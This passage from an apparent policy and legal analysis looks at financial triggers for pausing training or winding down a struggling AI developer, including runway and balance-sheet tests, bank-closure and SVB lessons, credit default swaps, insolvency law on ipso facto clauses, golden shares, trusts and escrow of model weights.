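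The clause has to cover companies that a state controls, because a state can invest through them. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for example, set up Humain, which builds data centres and develops Arabic language models. In February 2026 Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, 15% of a $20 billion round, so the investment would probably qualify for the exception.

Humain itself is a harder case because it depends on the state by design. A trigger that counted all public money would have frozen it on the day it opened. Paragraph 4 would count only unplanned additions to its budget. The state could avoid the trigger by publishing a very generous budget at the start, but this would at least show the trustee and the public how much it was prepared to spend.

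### Suing a state

A trustee trying to enforce a state's promise may find that no court will hear the claim. Sovereign immunity protects a state from being sued in another country's courts, though in the United States and Britain it generally does not cover the state's commercial dealings. A group of Credit Suisse bondholders sued Switzerland in New York for about $370 million. In July 2026 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because Switzerland had ordered the write-off as a regulator, not as a market participant, according to SRF's *Credit-Suisse-Notübernahme*. The problem did not arise in the Hong Kong keepwell cases because the defendants were companies linked to the Chinese state, not the state itself.

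Lending to a developer or buying its shares looks much more like commerce than cancelling bonds does, but a state that backs a developer should still waive its immunity in writing. The waiver should separately cover lawsuits and the seizure of the state's assets, because otherwise a trustee could win a judgment and collect nothing. The agreement can also provide for arbitration in a third country. It would be better still for the state to pay its share of the wind-down reserve at the start, which would avoid the need to sue for it.

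No contract can stop the developer's own government from passing a law to lift the freeze. Switzerland changed its ordinance within a day, and three and a half years later the bondholders had still recovered nothing. A government that wanted a training run badly enough could change the law too, but it would have to do so publicly.

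## Comparing the tests

The form of a parent company's or state's funding affects some tests more than others. Unlike a purchase of shares, a loan adds to the developer's debts, so two developers with the same bank balance can fail the balance-sheet test a year apart.

### One developer under each test

A hypothetical developer has $6 billion in cash, $5 billion of other assets and $9 billion of liabilities, none of which falls due for two years. It spends $2 billion a quarter more than it earns. Its backer replaces that money for four quarters and then stops. The table shows the developer's position at the end of each quarter, in billions of dollars, in two cases, one where the backer buys notes (counted at face value, ignoring interest) and one where it buys new shares.

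| Quarter | Cash | All assets | Liabilities, funded by notes | Liabilities, funded by shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 9 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 9 |

If the developer is funded by notes, it fails the balance-sheet test at the end of quarter 2, when it owes $13 billion and has assets of $11 billion. At that point it still has all of its $6 billion in cash and is due two more quarters of support. If it is funded by shares, it does not fail the test until the end of quarter 6, when it owes $9 billion and has assets of $7 billion, including $2 billion in cash.

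Suppose the runway test requires the developer to hold $5.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for winding the company down and $4 billion for two quarters of spending. The developer passes for as long as the backer pays and fails at the end of quarter 5, when it has $4 billion left. The result is the same whether the backer's funding takes the form of notes or shares. The cash runs out at the end of quarter 7, so the developer first misses a payment in quarter 8, with nothing left for a wind-down.

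The six-month test of inability to pay, from the sample payment-default clause, gives a date in between. The developer passes at the end of quarter 5, when its $4 billion exactly covers the next six months, and fails three months later, when it has $2 billion. This test differs from the runway test only in leaving out the $1.5 billion for closing down.

All these dates assume somebody acts on the last day of the quarter. If the figures take 45 days to prepare, the developer spends another $1 billion in the meantime. The share-funded developer that failed the balance-sheet test with $2 billion would then have $1 billion, which is too little to pay for its wind-down. If somebody acted on the runway test instead, the developer would have $3 billion after the same delay, twice what it needs.

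A drafter can work out how many quarters of spending the runway test should cover. Let W be the cost of winding down, B the spending per quarter, k the number of quarters covered and d the delay before anyone acts, also in quarters. If the backer pays nothing more and spending stays the same, the cash left when somebody acts is at least:

W + (k − 1 − d) × B

The minimum for k includes the 1 because a developer can pass one quarterly test by a dollar and then spend a full quarter's money before the next. With a delay of 45 days, k must be at least 1.5. A k of 1 would be too low. The developer would need $3.5 billion to pass, fail at the end of quarter 6 with $2 billion, and have $1 billion left when the trustee acted. Checking the cash monthly instead of quarterly reduces the 1 to a third.

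### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the notes are convertible and double in value as soon as the developer issues them, because its prospects have improved. At market value, its liabilities at the end of quarter 1 are $13 billion instead of $11 billion, so it fails a quarter earlier. If its prospects worsen and the notes fall to a quarter of their face value, its liabilities reach only $11 billion by the end of quarter 4, and it passes until the backer stops supporting it. The runway result is the same in both cases because the cash is the same. The same perverse effect made Anthropic's convertible notes look disastrous in a very good half-year.

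Suppose the backer never stops funding the developer. If it buys shares, the developer never fails any of the tests. If it buys notes, the developer never misses a payment, but it still fails the balance-sheet test at the end of quarter 2, and the shortfall grows by $2 billion every quarter. Whether that failure is a false alarm depends on what the trigger is for. A creditor who gets paid on time might consider it one, but the owners of a company that owes far more than it owns have a reason to gamble, even if their backer is patient.

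The result of the runway test also depends on how many quarters it covers. If it covered three quarters instead of two, the developer would need $7.5 billion and would fail on the first day, even though it would have a willing backer and a year of funding ahead of it.

Debts that fall due can matter more than monthly spending. If $3 billion of the original liabilities were a loan due in quarter 6, the developer would need $5 billion that quarter and have only $4 billion, so it would default two quarters sooner. It would still not fail a runway test based on ordinary spending until the end of quarter 5, perhaps only weeks before the default. If the test also counted any debt due within the same two quarters, the developer would need $8.5 billion at the end of quarter 4 and would fail then, because it would have only $6 billion.

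### Getting around the tests

At the end of quarter 5 the developer is $1.5 billion short on the runway test. It could pass by borrowing that sum on the last day of the quarter and repaying it the next morning, or by leaving $1.5 billion of bills unpaid until the quarter is over. Neither would help with the balance-sheet test, because cash and debts would rise by the same amount.

The balance-sheet test has the opposite weakness. At the end of quarter 6, the share-funded developer could persuade a valuer that its chips were worth $2 billion more than in its own figures. Its assets would then equal its liabilities and it would pass, but it would have no more cash than before. A good reason to use both tests is that a developer would need a different trick to pass each one.

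Some of these tricks are easy to block. The certifier can use the lowest cash balance of the quarter, leave out borrowed money due for repayment within the period the test covers, and subtract overdue bills. Forecasts of lower spending are harder to judge. With $4 billion in cash, the developer could pass at the end of quarter 5 by promising to spend $1.25 billion a quarter instead of $2 billion. The certifier should use actual spending from the past quarter until the cuts have happened, and the ban on cutting safety spending has to apply before the cuts are made.

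| Test | When it takes effect | Proof | Ways around it | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | Last, often with no cash left | Bank records | Paying only the bills that count; extensions from friendly creditors | Few, mostly disputed bills | Companies that file for bankruptcy while still paying, as Character.AI appears to have done |
| Inability to pay within six months | Some months before default | Bank records and a forecast | Optimistic forecasts of receipts | Developers about to sign a funding deal | Sudden seizures of cash |
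| Balance sheet | Years early or very late, depending on the funding | Accounts and a valuation | High asset values; commitments kept off the accounts | Companies with large debts and patient lenders | Companies with valuable assets and no cash |
| Runway | A chosen number of months before the cash runs out | Bank records and past spending | Overnight loans; unpaid bills | Companies that raise money late but do raise it | Companies with plenty of cash and debts they can never repay |
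| Market price | Within hours or days of bad news | Public prices | Trading to move the price | Frequent, when markets fall | Problems investors have not noticed |

### What comes before a default

Researchers have long argued about whether companies default because their assets are worth too little or because they run out of cash. *When Do Firms Default?*, by Sergei Davydenko, a finance professor at the University of Toronto, compares how well insolvency and illiquidity explain the timing of defaults. It measures insolvency by the market value of a company's assets relative to its debts, and illiquidity by its cash relative to the liabilities due soon.

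Asset value explained the timing of default better than most other commonly used measures combined, according to the abstract published by the Tinbergen Institute (2013). A shortage of cash added much less explanatory power, and how much it added depended on whether the company could raise money from outside. Most companies were short of both cash and value when they defaulted, but in a quarter of defaults the company was either insolvent with plenty of cash or solvent with almost none.

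A test of cash alone would miss companies that defaulted with enough cash, and a test of asset value alone would miss those that defaulted with enough assets. A test that required a shortage of both would miss about one default in four, even if the certifier applied it on the day of the default. That figure is a rough guide to how many failures a trigger would miss. It does not measure false alarms, which depend on how many weak companies survived.

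Davydenko found that the average company's assets were worth only around 60% of the face value of its debts when it defaulted, so companies often continue to pay long after their liabilities exceed their assets. The note-funded developer's assets cover 85% of its debts when it first fails the balance-sheet test, 65% at the end of quarter 4 and 53% at the end of quarter 5. If it behaved like the average company, it would default in quarter 5, but it has cash until the end of quarter 7. Davydenko (2005) warned in *Essays on risky debt* that predictions based on a fixed level of asset value would probably be wrong for many individual companies.

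This evidence supports the balance-sheet test less than it seems to. Davydenko used market values, which reflect what investors expect a company to earn, and the sample balance-sheet clause is written to exclude most of that value.

Low asset value leads to default partly because investors stop lending to a company they think is worth little. A developer with many possible investors may keep raising money until its value falls, but one with a single backer can lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its value, such as a change of strategy at the parent. Cash is therefore probably a better predictor of default for that developer than for the ordinary companies in the study.

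A company with a large bank balance can still be at risk of default. Acharya, Davydenko and Strebulaev found that cash protects companies from default in the short term, but that companies with more cash can be more likely to default in the long term. Risky companies save more because they expect trouble. A runway test partly deals with this by comparing cash with spending instead of setting a fixed sum. Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi found that high debt and low cash both predicted failure among American companies between 1963 and 2003, which is another reason to measure both debt and cash.

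None of these studies measured safety. If a developer ran short of cash for a year, rushed its tests and then found a new investor, a study of defaults would count it as a success and would count a pause in that year as a false alarm. The workplace-injury research suggests that financial pressure can do harm even at companies that never default. It therefore makes sense to accept more false alarms when triggering a pause than a lender would accept.

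### Rules for closing banks

American bank regulators use a balance-sheet trigger. Under a 1991 law, they impose stricter measures on a bank as its capital falls, a system called prompt corrective action. Capital is roughly the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its liabilities. Once it falls to 2% of assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close the bank or find another solution, so the law requires action while the bank is still solvent on paper.

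The process triggered by low bank capital worked badly in the financial crisis. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 300 bank failures after 2007, which cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Banks that went through the process before they failed did not cost the fund much less than failed banks that had skipped it, according to American Banker's *GAO*. The same article quotes the report's explanation that trouble with a bank's loans, earnings or managers usually appears before its capital falls. By the time capital is low enough to trigger the process, the bank may be too weak to save.

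Part of the delay came from accounting. Banks estimated loan losses from past loss rates, which had been low in the good years before the crisis. When borrowers stopped paying, the banks had to record the losses quickly, as GAO later explained, and their capital fell suddenly. An AI developer's capital could also fall suddenly if it recorded its chips at cost less depreciation and then had to write them down after a crash.

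In 1991, the year the law passed, GAO had already found that capital typically fell after a bank's problems had begun. It also examined 72 cases in which regulators were free to choose their response and concluded that they should have acted more forcefully in 37. Congress therefore had good reason to want a fixed trigger, but it chose capital, which GAO had found to be a late signal.

Some evidence points the other way. GAO (2007) found that in most of the cases it reviewed, regulators had responded to a bank's problems before its capital fell below the required level. A late trigger does less harm if somebody is already acting. But few banks were failing at the time of that review, which came before the crisis. *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that failed banks lost a larger share of their value under these rules than before them, though the property crash could account for some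 of the difference. The council of American financial regulators disputed GAO's criticism, according to American Banker.

A trigger set at capital equal to 2% of assets often came too late for banks, even though they have examiners, frequent reports and mostly ordinary loans. A similar trigger would probably work no better for an AI developer. A balance-sheet test, which is met only when liabilities exceed assets, would come even later on the same accounts. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes a measure based on a bank's bad loans, which would reveal weak banks long before they failed. The nearest equivalent for a developer is probably a cash forecast, since lost customers and rising computing bills affect cash before they use up the company's capital.

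### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how quickly a company can go from passing its tests to closing. The bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and they lost value when rates rose. Accounting rules still let the bank record bonds at cost if it intended to hold them until they matured. At the end of 2022 it recorded these bonds at about $91 billion, but they would have sold for about $76 billion. The $15 billion difference was almost as large as the bank's $16 billion of shareholders' equity.

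On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the morning after. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

A missed-payment test would have been triggered only when the bank was already closing. A balance-sheet test based on the accounts would not have been triggered, because the bank's reported capital was comfortably above the legal minimum. At market value, its capital had been close to zero for months. Federal Financial Analytics (2023), a consultancy that has long called for changes to the closure rules, suggests adding triggers based on this kind of unrecorded loss.

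Market values would have helped here, although they are misleading for a developer's convertible notes. The bank would have received $15 billion less if it had sold the bonds, and its customers could force it to sell. A drafter can therefore value the assets a developer might have to sell at market prices, and the debts it might have to repay at the cash owed.

Information alone would not have been enough. The Federal Reserve (2023) found that its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was, and did too little to get the weaknesses they found fixed. A trustee could make the same mistakes, so the early consequences should be automatic.

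A developer can suffer a run even though it has no depositors who can withdraw a quarter of its money in a day. Suppliers can ask for payment in advance, customers can stop prepaying, and a lender can seize its cash, as one did at Builder.ai. In *Illiquidity Component of Credit Risk*, Morris and Shin define this risk for a bank as the chance that a run destroys it when it would otherwise have survived. In their model, the risk falls as the bank's available cash rises relative to its short-term debts, and rises with uncertainty about the value of its assets. It is hard to predict what a developer's models will be worth in two years, so by this reasoning it should hold more cash than a company with more predictable assets.

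### Share prices

Investors react to bad news much sooner than accountants do, which is an advantage of using a market price as the trigger. Anthropic has had a public share price since November. But a trigger affects the company's value, and investors will take that into account.

Suppose a developer's shares are worth $40 if it can continue training and $25 if training is frozen, and a share price below $30 triggers the freeze. If investors expect no freeze, they pay $40 and there is no freeze. If they expect one, they pay $25 and the freeze takes effect. Either expectation would prove correct, so the same company could end up at either price with the same finances, and a rumour or a large sale of shares might decide which.

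The opposite problem arises if the trigger would help shareholders, perhaps because the backer has promised new money after a freeze. Suppose the shares are worth $25 without a freeze and $40 with one. No price is then consistent with what investors expect, because if they expect no freeze, the price is $25, which causes a freeze, and if they expect a freeze, the price is $40, which prevents it.

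Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, found both problems in a proposal for banks to issue debt that must convert into shares when the bank's share price falls below a set level. The share price that triggers conversion itself depends on whether the debt will convert. They concluded that there is a single stable price only if conversion moves no value between shareholders and debt holders, a condition that such proposals usually do not meet.

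This conclusion was too strong. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error that invalidates the main theorem in the version published in 2015, so a drafter should not assume that every price trigger has this flaw. But the two examples above do not depend on the theorem, and a freeze on training could easily change a developer's value enough to cause the first problem. A trigger that only requires the developer to send the trustee more figures is less likely to cause it, because it should have little effect on the price.

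### Oracle's credit default swaps

Another signal from the debt market is the fee for a credit default swap, a contract that works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays the fee yearly, and the seller pays out if the company goes bankrupt or misses a payment on its bonds. The fee rises when investors think default is more likely.

OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026, so investors who worry about it watch Oracle, its main supplier of computing, instead. Oracle has a contract with OpenAI worth $300 billion over five years, according to Infobae, and has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. On 4 December 2026 the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years reached a record 3.85% of the sum insured, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*. A year earlier it was about 1.26%, according to CNA's *Explainer-What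 are credit default swaps and why are investors watching Oracle's?*. The record came just after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its internal revenue target for the fourth quarter by nearly 20%.

Traders often convert the fee into a rough chance of default by dividing it by the share of the debt that lenders would lose. Assuming a 60% loss, as is common, a fee of 3.85% implies a 6.4% chance of default each year, or about 27% over five years. The same calculation for December 2025 gives about 10%. These figures probably overstate the chance of default, because sellers also charge for taking a risk that is hard to get rid of.

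As a trigger for OpenAI, Oracle's price has several weaknesses:

- Banks that lend for data centres buy the swaps to protect themselves. In November 2025 Morgan Stanley thought that this might be a larger cause of recent buying than other hedging, according to Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025).
- Some buyers are betting against AI in general. Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* reported in 2025 that trading had reached about $5 billion in seven weeks, up from little more than $200 million a year before, although few people expected Oracle to default soon.
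- Even for large companies there may be fewer than ten trades a day, as CNA explains, so one small trade can move the price a lot.
- Data providers disagree. On the day of the 3.85% record, another provider's figure was 3.93%, according to *Oracle Anleihen*, a report on a German investment site. A trigger set at 3.9% would have depended on which one the contract named.

Oracle also said in November that it had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract, and S&P still rated its debt investment grade, though only just. The swap market could be right if S&P is slow to update its ratings. But if OpenAI's right to train new models depended on the price of Oracle's swaps, anyone who owned them could profit by pushing the price up. The resulting freeze on training would also make Oracle look riskier and push the price up further.

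The rise is still useful information. It would be reasonable to require a new cash forecast from OpenAI within a week if the 30-day average price exceeds a set level, and to take no other action based on the price alone.

### Combining the tests

Suppose 10 of 100 invented developers will fail within two years. Each of two tests catches 8 of the 10 and also flags 18 of the 90 that will survive. A drafter can act when a developer fails either test or only when it fails both. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the average results are:

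| Rule | Failures caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 8 | 18 |
| Either test | 9.6 | 32.4 |
| Both tests | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Real tests share some errors because a balance sheet includes the cash that a runway test measures. This makes the difference between the rules smaller but does not change their order.

A pause is reversible, so meeting either test can be enough to trigger it. A wind-down is final and expensive. Davydenko, Strebulaev and Zhao (2011), in *A Market-Based Study of the Cost of Default*, estimated that default costs an average company 21.7% of the market value of its assets. The cost was 14.7% when the company renegotiated its bonds and 30.5% when it went bankrupt. For a developer with assets worth $11 billion, those last two costs would be about $1.6 billion and $3.4 billion. An unnecessary wind-down could waste a similar amount, so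 a wind-down needs stronger evidence than a pause.

A double test has a precedent in banking. *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger* (McDonald 2011) proposed bank debt that would convert into shares only if both the bank's share price and an index of financial companies were low. An industry index would be a poor second condition for an AI developer, because a developer can fail while the rest of the industry does well. Combining a cash test with a balance-sheet test would work better.

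A combined trigger could work like this, with illustrative numbers:

1. **Closer reporting.** After one balance-sheet failure or a sustained fall in market prices, the developer sends the trustee its cash position every week and a balance sheet every month.
2. **Pause.** New training runs stop after any one of four events: a runway failure, a payment default, balance-sheet failures at two quarter-ends in a row, or a backer's withdrawal. The closer reporting starts then too, if it has not already.
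3. **Wind-down on two tests.** The board must start a wind-down, or convince the trustee within 45 days that it need not, if two things are true. Cash is below the cost of a wind-down plus one quarter's spending, and the developer has failed the balance-sheet test or missed a payment.
4. **Wind-down on cash alone.** The same duty applies, whatever the balance sheet shows, once cash falls to the cost of a wind-down plus 45 days' spending.

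For the share-funded developer at the start of this section, the pause begins when the backer withdraws at the end of quarter 4, with $6 billion in the bank. If the backer conceals its decision, the runway test starts the pause at the end of quarter 5, with $4 billion. One month later the developer has $3.3 billion, which is less than the $3.5 billion in step 3, and its assets of $8.3 billion are now less than its liabilities. If the board and trustee then take the full 45 days to decide, and the pause has saved no money, $2.3 billion remains for a wind-down that costs $1.5 billion. With quarterly figures, the board and trustee would not have started deciding until the end of quarter 6, and would have finished with $1 billion left.

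If the backer buys notes instead, the pause begins at the end of quarter 3, after the second balance-sheet failure. The developer still has plenty of cash then, so step 3 does not apply until the end of quarter 6. A backer that intended to keep paying could end the pause without spending anything by converting $4 billion of its notes into shares, which would reduce liabilities to $11 billion, equal to the assets. To keep them equal, the backer would have to convert another $2 billion each quarter or buy shares instead of notes from then on. Some backers would refuse, because creditors are paid before shareholders if the company fails.

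Step 4 is for the one in four defaults in which the company has only one financial problem. Suppose the share-funded developer owned $9 billion of chips and buildings instead of $5 billion. Its assets would never fall below its liabilities, even on the day its cash ran out, so the two tests in step 3 would not both fail until it missed a payment. Step 4 would apply when its cash fell to $2.5 billion, about ten weeks into quarter 6. After 45 days of discussion, it would have the $1.5 billion it needed to wind down. A drafter who doubted the estimate of wind-down costs, or doubted that the board would decide on time, would set the threshold above $2.5 billion.

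## Making the trigger hold when insolvency proceedings begin

A combined trigger works only if the trustee can still act when the developer fails a test. If the developer files for insolvency first, a clause that was valid before the filing may no longer have any effect.

The main obstacle is the law on ipso facto clauses, which end or change a contract because one side has become insolvent or entered insolvency proceedings. American suppliers once used them freely. Congress overrode most of them in 1978 because they often hampered the debtor's rehabilitation, according to CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*. That was reasonable, since a company is unlikely to recover if its landlord and cloud provider both end their contracts the day it files for bankruptcy. But a training freeze that takes effect because a developer is running out of money looks very much like an ipso facto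 clause.

### What the law bars, and from when

Once a US bankruptcy case begins, section 365(e)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code (govinfo, *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 365*) bars anyone from ending or changing a lease, or a contract that both sides still have to perform, solely because of a term about the debtor's insolvency, "financial condition" or bankruptcy filing. "Financial condition" is broad enough to cover a runway test as well as a balance-sheet test.

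In Britain, the *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020* added section 233B to the Insolvency Act. It bars suppliers from ending a contract, or doing "any other thing" under it, because the customer has entered administration, liquidation or a similar procedure. Suppliers also cannot use termination rights that arose before the procedure began. The section binds only suppliers, according to Wright Hassall's *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020 imposes significant changes on supply contracts*, so it does not affect a freeze in the developer's own charter. Pinsent Masons says the section's exclusions mainly cover financial services.

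Article 7(5) of *Directive (EU) 2019/1023* (2019) is narrower. It protects a company trying to restructure its debts, and it lists only four forbidden grounds: asking for a restructuring, being granted a restructuring, asking for a stay (a temporary halt to creditors' claims), and being granted a stay.

| Law | What it bars | From when | A right used earlier | A right left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
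| US, section 365(e) | Ending or changing a contract solely because of the debtor's finances or the filing | The filing | Stands, but the debtor may be able to drop the contract | Lost, if it depends on the debtor's finances |
| UK, section 233B | A supplier ending a contract or changing its terms because of the proceedings | The start of the proceedings | Stands | Blocked during the proceedings, unless the administrator or a court agrees |
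| EU, Article 7(5) | Withholding performance, ending or changing a contract, or demanding early payment, solely on the four grounds | The request | Stands | Survives if it depends on finances, unless national law is stricter |

Missed payments follow different rules. In the United States, a separate automatic stay usually prevents a supplier from ending a contract over an old unpaid bill without the court's permission. The debtor can keep the contract if it pays what it owes. Article 7(4) of the European directive stops creditors covered by a stay from ending a contract over old unpaid bills if the business needs it for day-to-day operations.

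### A right lost in seven weeks

Suppose an invented British developer has a computing contract that lets the supplier withdraw training capacity after a runway failure.

- **30 June:** The developer has six months of cash left and fails the test.
- **14 August:** The certifier reports the failure, and a 30-day grace period begins.
- **13 September:** The grace period ends, and the supplier may withdraw the capacity.
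- **15 September:** The backer promises new money soon, and the supplier agrees to wait until 15 November.
- **1 November:** With 60 days of cash left, the directors put the company into administration.
- **15 November:** No money has arrived. The supplier tries to withdraw the capacity and finds that it can't.

The supplier had 49 days to act. To withdraw the capacity now, it needs the consent of the administrator, who may want to finish the training run so that the model sells for more. Otherwise it needs a court's permission, which depends on whether continuing would cause the supplier hardship, and danger to the public does not count as hardship to the supplier. If it had withdrawn the capacity on 14 September, section 233B would not have required it to restore the service.

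In the United States, the supplier would have lost the same right on 1 November because the right depended on the developer's finances. The European directive alone would not have stopped the supplier from using it, since a runway failure is not one of its four grounds, but some countries' own laws are stricter.

The best protection is to make the freeze automatic, so that it takes effect on 13 September even if nobody sends a letter. Even then, an American court can let the developer "reject" the contract containing the freeze. Rejection counts as a breach, which might leave the trustee with only a claim for damages. The trustee would struggle to prove a financial loss, as did the Chinese subsidiaries whose parent broke its keepwell promise. A court might still order the developer to keep its promise not to train, but a drafter should not rely on that.

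These laws also help with an orderly closure. Section 233B stops a cloud supplier from switching off the computers that a developer needs for monitoring just because the developer has entered administration. The supplier also may not demand payment of old bills as a condition of continuing the service.

These rules give the developer much less protection against a backer. Section 365(e)(2) exempts contracts to lend money or to issue the debtor's shares, so a backer can have a clause that ends its funding when the developer files. Section 365(c) also prevents the developer from holding the backer to such a contract. A binding loan facility that counted as committed support could therefore be worth nothing once the developer files. This is a strong reason for the backer to pay its share of the wind-down reserve in advance, or at least to owe it directly to the trustee.

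### Taking property away and suspending a duty

English judges developed a much older rule, the anti-deprivation rule. It stops a contract from taking property away from a company because it has gone bankrupt, when its creditors would otherwise share that property. In 1873 the courts applied it to an inventor, Jeavons, who had sold two companies a patent for armour plate in return for royalties and then borrowed £12,500 from them. Under the agreement, the companies could keep half the royalties towards the loan, and the other half too if Jeavons went bankrupt. The judges let them keep the first half but not the second.

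The leading modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Belmont Park Investments PTY Limited v BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited* (2011). Investors bought notes, and their money went into safe assets held as security. A Lehman Brothers company had first claim on those assets under a swap, but the investors would move ahead of it if it defaulted. After Lehman collapsed, the company argued that this switch in priority took away its property because it was bankrupt.

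The court upheld the switch. It held that the rule does not apply to a commercial deal made in good faith unless one of the deal's main purposes is to take property away on bankruptcy. Nor does the rule apply if the company loses the property for a reason other than bankruptcy. The court also gave weight to the fact that the investors' money had bought the assets, though that alone would not have been enough. In *Good Faith, Flawed Assets and the Emasculation of the UK Anti‐Deprivation Rule*, Worthington (2012) argues that the decision leaves the rule with a much smaller role.

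A training freeze should do well under this test, because it is meant to protect the public and doesn't transfer the developer's property to anyone else. A clause that transferred the model weights to the backer when the developer went into liquidation would be much easier to challenge.

*Lomas v Firth Rixson*, another Lehman case, suggests that suspending a duty is safer than ending it. Under section 2(a)(iii) of the ISDA Master Agreement, one side need not pay while the other is in default. Some companies would have owed Lehman money if they ended their swaps, so they left the swaps in place and didn't pay. The Court of Appeal accepted this in 2012, according to Global Insolvency's *English Court of Appeal Upholds ISDA Master Agreement in LBIE Judgment* (2012). The debt still existed, but the duty to pay it would not begin until Lehman corrected the default, which might never happen. Lehman's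 creditors had lost no asset, because no payment had fallen due.

This argument has limits. According to the summary of *Lomas (Administrators of Lehman Brothers International (Europe)) v JFB Firth Rixson Inc*, the High Court had distinguished payment for something already delivered from payment for something still to come. A customer that has already received its goods is in a weaker position to withhold payment.

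An AI developer's computing contract could relieve the supplier of its duty to supply training capacity while the developer is failing the runway test. The duty would return when the developer passes, as it should after a pause. This wording also fits section 233B better, because the ban on using older rights covers rights to *terminate* a contract or supply. A suspension that began before administration is not obviously a termination, though a court could disagree, especially if the suspension never ended.

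The same wording gives little protection in the United States. On nearly identical facts, a New York bankruptcy judge ordered Metavante to resume its payments to Lehman. The judge also held that Metavante had lost its right to end the swap by waiting about a year.

American and English courts may also disagree about terms triggered by a parent's bankruptcy. Lehman's parent company filed 18 days before the subsidiary in the Belmont case. An American judge who considered the same notes in 2010 treated the parent's filing as a forbidden ground for the switch and refused to enforce it. Later American courts enforced similar terms, but under an exemption for swaps that would not cover a training freeze. A trigger based on a parent's bankruptcy should therefore also take effect before the developer files.

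### Vetoes over a filing

American courts do not let a company sign away its right to file for bankruptcy, so giving the trustee a veto over bankruptcy would not stop a filing from cutting off the trigger. Carlson (2023), in *Can “Golden Shares” and “Blocking Directors” Actually Prevent Filings?*, quotes one appeals court's explanation that shrewd creditors would otherwise demand a waiver of that right every time.

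Some lenders have tried to get the same result with a special share. *In re Intervention Energy Holdings, LLC* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, 2016) concerned an oil and gas company that had broken its loan terms. In return for overlooking the breach, the lender paid $1 for one of the company's 22,000,001 units and gained a veto over bankruptcy. The company filed anyway, owing about $140 million. The judge held that the veto was void and "tantamount to an absolute waiver" of the right to file, because its holder was really a creditor and owed no duty to anyone but itself. Haynes Boone's *Fifth Circuit Is Asked to Consider the Validity of the Golden Share* quotes the passage.

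A veto over bankruptcy can be easier to enforce when a real investor holds it. In the Fifth Circuit's *Franchise Servs. of N. Am., Inc. v. U.S. Tr* (2018), a shareholder had put $15 million into a car rental company and received all its preferred stock and a right to vote on any bankruptcy. The company filed without holding the vote, and argued that the shareholder's parent was a creditor because the company had refused to pay the parent's $3 million bill. The court dismissed the bankruptcy and left the voting right in force. But Mondaq's *In re Franchise Services of North America, Inc* warns that the court limited its decision to those facts and did not approve such vetoes in general.

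A safety trustee fits neither case because it has not lent to the developer or invested in it. In an Illinois decision described in Mondaq's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Invalidates on Public Policy Grounds a Golden Share Provision*, the court struck down a veto held by an independent director who was not expressly bound to act in the company's interest. For the same reason, a court might strike down a veto held by a trustee whose duty is to the public.

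The veto could also do harm, because bankruptcy can stop a lender from seizing the servers that monitoring depends on. A trustee who cares about safety may therefore want the developer to file. The special share would be better used to control new training runs, transfers of model weights and changes to the trigger, while the board decides whether to file.

### Charters, trusts and escrow

Those narrower powers are weaker after a filing. In an American reorganisation the existing board usually stays in charge and the charter still applies, but the court can approve a sale without asking shareholders. In a liquidation an outsider takes over, and the right to elect directors gives its holder very little control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have this problem, because its power comes from electing the board.

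| Instrument | What it can do before a filing | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Charter term | Stop the board from starting a training run | Some force while the old board remains |
| Special voting share | Block a transfer of weights or a change to the trigger | Little, once a court approves a sale or an outsider takes control |
| Trust holding the reserve | Keep money away from managers and lenders | The money, if it went into the trust early enough |
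| Escrow of weights | Keep an unreleased model from being copied or sold | A delay, until a court orders its release |
| Licence condition | Forbid unsafe conduct | The full rule, if it concerns safety and not debt |

A trust is the most reliable place to keep the wind-down reserve, but it has to own the money from the beginning. If the agreement transfers the reserve to the trust only when the developer goes bankrupt, the transfer resembles that of the second half of Jeavons's royalties. Courts can also reverse some payments made shortly before a bankruptcy. The UK Supreme Court noted that a court in Britain can undo a gift, whenever it was made, if its purpose was to put assets beyond creditors' reach. The backer should ideally pay its share straight into the trust, so that the money never belongs to the developer. Any surplus can go to creditors after the wind-down, which gives them less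 reason to object.

In escrow, an outside agent holds something valuable until a stated event occurs. Software customers often use it to get a copy of the source code if their supplier fails. Doing the same with model weights would be dangerous, because each handover would create another copy to protect. An agent could instead hold part of the key needed to decrypt a model that the developer has finished but not released. This would not work for models already in use, because the developer needs working copies to serve its customers.

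The release condition should not mention insolvency. A rule that nobody may receive the key without passing a security audit applies whether or not the developer is solvent, so it is not an ipso facto clause. Drafters can write other requirements the same way, because many of the things a trigger protects, such as weight security and incident response, should be compulsory at all times.

### Powers that regulators keep

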